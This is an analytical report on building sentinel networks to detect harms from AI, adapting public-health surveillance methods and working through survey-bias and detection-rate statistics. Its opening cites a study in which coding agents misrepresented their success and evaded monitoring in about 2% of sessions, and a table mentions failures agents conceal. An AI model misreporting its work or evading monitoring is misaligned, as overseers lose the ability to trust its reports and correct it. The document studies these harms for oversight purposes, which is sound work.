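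Researchers can sometimes work without relying on the developer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own use. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. These rates may not apply to companies that keep their sessions private. Outsiders can also test a product's safeguards directly. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, while a separate report found that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents to suicide risks (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

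### Conversations that developers cannot see

A developer's data cover only its own products, and often only some of the users. Anthropic's pilot excluded business customers, and OpenAI's published usage data cover only individual plans. Technical settings can also create gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude with its biological weapons filters off, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations for review.

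Developers see even less of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Those conversations never reach the company that trained the model, and they may differ from the ones it can see. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave models 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model produced a violation in response to 44% of them, compared with less than 16% for every leading closed model. The prompts do not represent ordinary use, but people whom closed models refuse have a reason to switch to open-weight ones. If they did, the closed model's developer would record a fall in misuse that had only moved to another model. A psychiatrist or an emergency doctor could still see the harm, whichever model the person had used.

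## Which methods transfer to AI, and how a sentinel network could be designed

Clinicians, judges, engineers and developers each see a different part of the harm from AI and miss different people. The table compares the six AI cases with the three public-health systems.

| Case | Who observes | Is exposure known? | Nil returns? | Outside check | Main group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza networks | Family doctors, hospital staff | Partly, from estimated catchments | Yes | Insurance records (France) | People who do not seek care |
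| British physician schemes | Specialist doctors | Yes, from national statistics | Yes | A second list, if independent | Patients who never reach these specialists |
| HIV testing in antenatal clinics | Clinics and laboratories | Yes, every woman tested | Yes, as negative tests | Household surveys | Men, and women who are not pregnant |
| Psychiatric services | Psychiatrists and their colleagues | No | No | None yet | Chatbot users who never reach psychiatric care |
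| Hospitals that use AI | Doctors, nurses, safety staff | Yes, where the hospital logs use | No | Review of random outputs, rarely done | Small and rural hospitals |
| Courts | Judges, opposing lawyers | Yes, from lists of filings | No | Random audit, not yet done | Briefs that nobody checks |
| Software engineers | Engineers who post on X | No | No | Logs and recorded sessions | Failures that agents conceal |
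| Driverless cars | The companies that run them | Yes, in miles | Yes, since April 2026 | Police notices, since July 2026 | Events a company fails to report |
| Developers' conversation data | AI classifiers | Yes, in conversations | In effect, as unflagged conversations | Donated transcripts, so far only proposed | Users of open-weight models |

Among the AI cases, the driverless-car records most resemble the public-health systems. The psychiatric records resemble them least, because the level of exposure is unknown and there are no nil returns or outside checks.

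### Choosing sites and collecting nil returns

Site selection transfers to AI, but organisers would need to spread their sites across products and types of deployer as well as regions. Iowa's planners counted the people within 20 miles of a clinic because influenza patients tend to go somewhere nearby, whereas people encounter AI through a product, wherever they live. For hospital tools, organisers could begin with the American Hospital Association's survey of which hospitals use AI, then weight the results by size and location, much as the French network weights its regions. Organisers could not use the Texas method until researchers had enough outcome data.

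Chatbots are harder to monitor because most users did not get them from a hospital. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. Only 15% of those users, or about 5% of all adults, had used a product from a health-care provider. A network of hospitals that monitored only their own tools would miss most of this use. Clinics that asked patients about any chatbot they use would cover more of it, but only among people who come to a clinic.

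Nil returns probably transfer most easily, since they need only a short monthly form. But "nothing to report" could mean that a psychiatrist asked every patient about chatbots and found no harm, or asked nobody. The form should therefore record the number of patients asked as well as the number of cases. A nil return of "no cases among 380 patients asked" also supplies a denominator.

### Rotating reporters, overlapping lists and surveys

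Most British chest physicians in the reporting scheme have to report for only one month a year. The same arrangement could suit a large profession, such as psychologists or software engineers, if organisers assigned the months at random so that some people were always reporting when a new model appeared. It would work badly in a small network. If 40 clinics took turns, only three or four would report in any month, and each reported case would count as 12 in the annual estimate, so estimates for rare harms would mostly reflect chance.

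Capture-recapture transfers poorly to AI because incident lists that draw on the same news stories overlap too much, and lists from different professions may not overlap at all. Clinics could produce more suitable lists if their health service gave each patient a single number that researchers could encrypt and match. Even then, a psychiatric ward and an emergency department would both tend to record the most severe cases.

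Calibration against an independent source is more promising, but a household survey would find too few victims of a rare harm. Reviewers can instead check a random sample of an AI scribe's notes, a court's briefs or a coding agent's completed tasks, because each leaves a record to verify. They can't check for psychiatric harm, such as delusions, this way. A survey can show how many people use chatbots, but finding those who became ill would take medical interviews with a very large sample.

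### Models that change and models that fail together

HIV researchers could reuse a correction factor for several years because the bias in their clinics usually changed slowly, but a chatbot can change within weeks. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published test results to estimate that, in conversations about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A survey in June would have measured the effects of a product that behaved very differently by the autumn.

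A new model can also change the share of cases that professionals notice, so the correction factor for June's reports may be wrong for October's, even if every clinic keeps using the same reporting form.

Mengesha and colleagues also compared 2024 with 2025. They estimated that bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the number of bad responses per relevant conversation fell by almost half. A yearly comparison cannot show a problem that begins and ends within a year, such as the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after about a week.

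Because of such changes, frequent small checks would work better than an occasional large one. A hospital that reviews 20 of its AI scribe's notes every week checks about as many a year as one that reviews 1,000 every January, and it can see whether errors increased after an update. Sites should also record the product, its version if known, and the dates of the harm and the report.

Case definitions are also unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the balance between fixed categories and open-ended description as an unsolved question. A network could use a fixed definition for counting and a free-text box for anything else that worries the clinician. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, in searches of incident databases, a definition may be too narrow if many entries match only part of it. Sentinel sites could record partial matches too. When organisers revise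 a definition, they should apply both the old and new versions for a time, or the revision will look like a change in harm.

Influenza also spreads from place to place, so one clinic may see it weeks before another, whereas a faulty AI model can fail everywhere on the same day. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a widely used American model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Other hospitals had bought the model from the same supplier.

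Forty clinics with one supplier provide much less independent evidence than forty with different suppliers. They would quickly reveal a fault in that supplier's product but could not detect one in a competitor's. Spreading the clinics evenly over ten products would cover all ten but leave only four clinics to detect a fault in each. An early-warning network could reasonably concentrate on the few products with the most users, as long as nobody treats its results as typical of the rest.

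Some faults become visible only when sites compare results. The same paper describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the two hospital systems that supplied its training images, so this shortcut improved its score on images from those two systems. On images from a third system, its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A doctor at either of the first two would have had little reason to report anything, so a network needs to collect performance figures as well as incidents.

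However much the clinics improved, they would miss users who never see a professional. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that detecting harms too private or diffuse for anyone to report requires population surveys and data from the platforms.

### What a thousand replies are worth

An organiser might try to make up for such gaps by asking every professional in a country. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that shows why this can fail. For any sample, random or not, the difference between its average and the true average is:

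error = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

Here f is the share of the population that replies, the standard deviation measures how much people differ in whatever the survey measures, and the correlation is between that quantity and replying. The formula is exact if the answers are accurate. Random sampling keeps the correlation extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to reply.

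Suppose 10% of a country's 100,000 mental health professionals have seen a patient harmed by a chatbot. Researchers survey all of them and 1,000 reply, and the correlation between replying and having seen a case is 0.05. The square root is about 9.95 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.3, or about 15 percentage points. The survey estimate would be about 25% instead of 10%.

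A random sample of only four professionals would have about the same typical error as these 1,000 replies. In this example, a correlation of 0.05 means that people who have seen a case are about three times as likely to reply as people who have not (2.5% compared with 0.8%). A difference that large seems quite possible in a survey about a worrying new problem.

The American Psychological Association received 1,242 replies from about 22,000 psychologists. With a correlation of 0.05, these would be as informative as about 24 replies from a random sample, and with a correlation of 0.01, just under 600. Nobody can tell from the replies which correlation is closer, because they contain no information about the psychologists who didn't reply. Meng suggests taking a plausible range for the correlation from similar surveys whose errors later became known.

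Under the formula, a fixed budget is also better spent pursuing replies from a small random sample than inviting more people. If organisers drew 2,000 names at random and pursued them until 1,000 replied, the same correlation would produce an error of only 1.5 percentage points, and the replies would be about as accurate as a random sample of 330. A higher response rate also limits the largest possible error. About 200 of the 2,000 would have seen a case, so even if all of them replied, the result could not exceed about 20%. In the survey of 100,000, all 1,000 replies could in theory come from people who had seen a case, which would give a result of 100%.

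Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States are a real example, because researchers could check them against the government's count of first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*.

| Survey | Typical number of replies | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
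| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 percentage points |

In April, a week of responses to the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its managers did not adjust for education or race, and people without a college degree were badly underrepresented. But the Census Bureau adjusted for both and was still wrong by 14 points, so weighting by such characteristics does not reliably remove the bias. The most accurate survey recruited people by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none.

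The errors of the two large surveys were only a few percentage points in January but grew later, so both surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was increasing. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that Meng's correlation cannot show whether a survey is good for tracking trends. The designers had intended their survey for comparing places, times and groups.

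There is some support for using the survey to compare places, since by May its ranking of the states agreed fairly well with the official vaccination figures, though in March it had barely agreed at all. AI harms have no equivalent of the official vaccine count, so nobody could tell whether a sentinel network's ranking was as accurate as the survey's in May or as poor as in March.

### A network of 40 clinics

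A small network with a high response rate avoids much of this problem, but it may detect very few cases. Suppose 40 clinics each see 500 patients a month who use chatbots, and chatbots seriously harm 1 in 10,000 of these patients each month. Suppose also that clinicians recognise 30% of the cases and report half of those.

expected reports = 40 × 500 × 1/10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 a month

The clinics see two harmed patients a month and send about one report every three months. If cases occur independently, the chance of at least one report is 26% in a month (1 − e^(−0.3)) and 83% in six months (1 − e^(−1.8)). If a model were on the market for only two months, there would be a 55% chance that the clinics sent no report.

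| Change to the network | Reports a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 26% | 83% |
| Clinicians report 90% of recognised cases | 0.54 | 42% | 96% |
| 80 clinics instead of 40 | 0.6 | 45% | 97% |
| Clinicians recognise 90% of cases | 0.9 | 59% | over 99% |
| 90% recognition and 90% reporting | 1.62 | 80% | over 99% |

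Better recognition helps most, because the network loses most cases by failing to recognise them. Organisers would need 120 clinics to gain as much by expanding the network. Asking every patient a fixed question is probably the cheapest way to improve recognition, though recognising 90% of cases would be difficult for a harm as hard to attribute to AI as a delusion.

More questions would also produce more false reports. If clinicians wrongly blamed a chatbot for the illness of 1 in 20,000 of these patients, they would send one false report a month, more than three times the number of true reports in the original design. The network would need a second step, like the British paediatricians' questionnaire, in which researchers examine each report and, if the patient agrees, the chatbot conversations.

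Six months without a report would make a monthly harm rate above 1 in 6,000 unlikely, but it would not rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 6,000, the original network would receive three reports on average in that time and would have only a 5% chance of receiving none. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of receiving none would be 17%. If ten million people in the country used chatbots and faced the same risk, that rate would mean 1,000 seriously harmed people a month.

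This reasoning also depends on the assumed recognition rate. If clinicians recognised 3% of cases instead of 30%, six months without a report would rule out only rates above about 1 in 600. Organisers could test recognition by giving clinicians written case histories, as researchers did with occupational asthma, or by having a specialist interview a random sample of patients.

The network would be poor at tracking trends in a harm this rare. It would receive an average of 3.6 reports a year, but would receive seven or more by chance in about one year in 14, so a doubling in reports would be weak evidence that the harm had become more common. For a harm that affected 1 in 1,000 patients a month, it would receive an average of 36 reports a year, and a doubling would be easy to detect.

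### Four ways to collect reports

Reporting by the whole public, as Dai and colleagues propose, is best for discovering new kinds of harm, because people use AI in more ways than any organiser could list. Users noticed the sycophantic ChatGPT update within days, and a network of 40 clinics would almost certainly have missed it. Karine Gentelet similarly argues in *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that regulation built around anticipated threats leaves out what citizens experience.

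Public reports can also show which groups are harmed most. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. If pregnancy appointments make up 20% of the consultations in which an AI scribe runs but 40% of the complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of two. The error rate in those appointments must then be at least 1.6 times the average (2 ÷ 1.25), provided that complaints per error are at most 25% higher there than average.

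The researchers tested the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the settings, it would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The method also requires data on who was exposed, and publicity about myocarditis in young men could have made them more likely to report it.

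Public reporting has other weaknesses, most of which Dai and colleagues acknowledge. People may not know that they can report, or may organise to flood the system with complaints. A developer that runs the system can ignore the findings, while an outside group may run out of money. Reports also do little good if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from studying the complaints as a whole.

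*AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes software that would remove the need for professionals to file reports. It would record each AI recommendation and compare it with what the expert then did. If the AI suggests one drug and the doctor prescribes another, the software logs a correction. This could catch frequent, minor errors that nobody would bother to report. The software also records accepted recommendations, which supply the denominator for calculating how often experts correct the AI. Hospitals could keep using the system after switching to another AI model.

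It would not catch an error that the expert also missed, since an accepted mistake looks the same as an accepted correct answer. A correction also doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, because the doctor may be following habit. Tempest-Walters recognises that experts' biases could become entrenched and proposes checking their decisions against patients' outcomes. The reasoning could also become circular, because the system would warn experts about recommendations like those their colleagues had rejected, and if the warnings led to more rejections, it could count these as evidence that the warnings were right. The evidence for the system is slight so far. One ophthalmologist reviewed its summaries and scores for three cases and agreed with 17 of 18 entries.

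A universal legal duty to report would not depend on anyone's willingness to take part. Abraham and colleagues favour extending the EU's duty to all types of AI incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. Companies can also supply information that clinics don't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models included a request for developers to reconstruct the chain of events and identify the outputs that contributed to the incident. Mandatory reporting is therefore best for severe events that a company can detect, such as a crash or a security breach, and for finding out why they happened.

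A legal duty to report works less well when the company does not know about the harm or when a busy professional has to fill in the form. Belgian doctors must by law report Legionnaires' disease, yet all the country's sources together recorded only about one case in ten. The EU has adopted the proposed delay to its rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This probably delays the reporting duty too.

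Selected professional sites are best for measuring a serious harm that someone has already described, especially one that victims do not recognise. A person who believes a chatbot has revealed a divine mission is unlikely to complain, but a psychiatrist can diagnose the delusion, ask how it began and follow the patient's recovery. None of the other three methods can do this reliably.

The organisers of the British paediatricians' card change its list of disorders as studies begin and end. An AI sentinel network could similarly add a harm to its form when public complaints or company reports suggest a new problem, and remove it once researchers have a good estimate.

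### Confidentiality, liability and the reasons to report

Professionals have different reasons to stay silent. A psychiatrist has limited time and must protect the patient's privacy. A doctor who signed an AI scribe's faulty note, or an engineer whose employer forbids disclosure, may fear the consequences of reporting. Gentelet says some people she speaks to worry about legal action if they protest against an AI system at work.

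Aviation deals with this by separating reports from punishment. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence (*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, 2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to add the same separation, along with independent investigators, to the EU's rules for AI.

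The European Commission wants the EU's reporting duty both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability. These aims conflict, because a company that expects a report to be used against it has a reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly. Of the 20 jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only India deliberately separates reporting from penalties. Its guidelines for a national AI incident database say that reports should carry no threat of punishment.

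A law could protect professionals who report harm without protecting the product from lawsuits. It could prevent courts and employers from using a doctor's report against the doctor, while leaving the patient free to sue the developer or the hospital using medical records and conversation logs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that mandatory duties usually fall on businesses, and this arrangement would fit that pattern because companies would have to report, while professionals could do so safely.

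If the network removes all names to protect confidentiality, researchers cannot tell whether two clinics have reported the same patient or whether the developer already knows about the case. A body independent of both the regulator and the developers could hold the identities and give researchers only coded records. It could publish results by type and size of clinic without naming any, so that outsiders could see which kinds of clinic were missing from the network.

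Reporters also need a reason to continue after the first few months. The network could pay clinics for the time screening takes, but it should pay the same for a nil return as for a case, or it will encourage doubtful reports. It could also tell clinicians what investigators found, as ECRI does, and warn them about problems at other sites. A clinician who has sent only nil returns for a year would then still get something useful from taking part.
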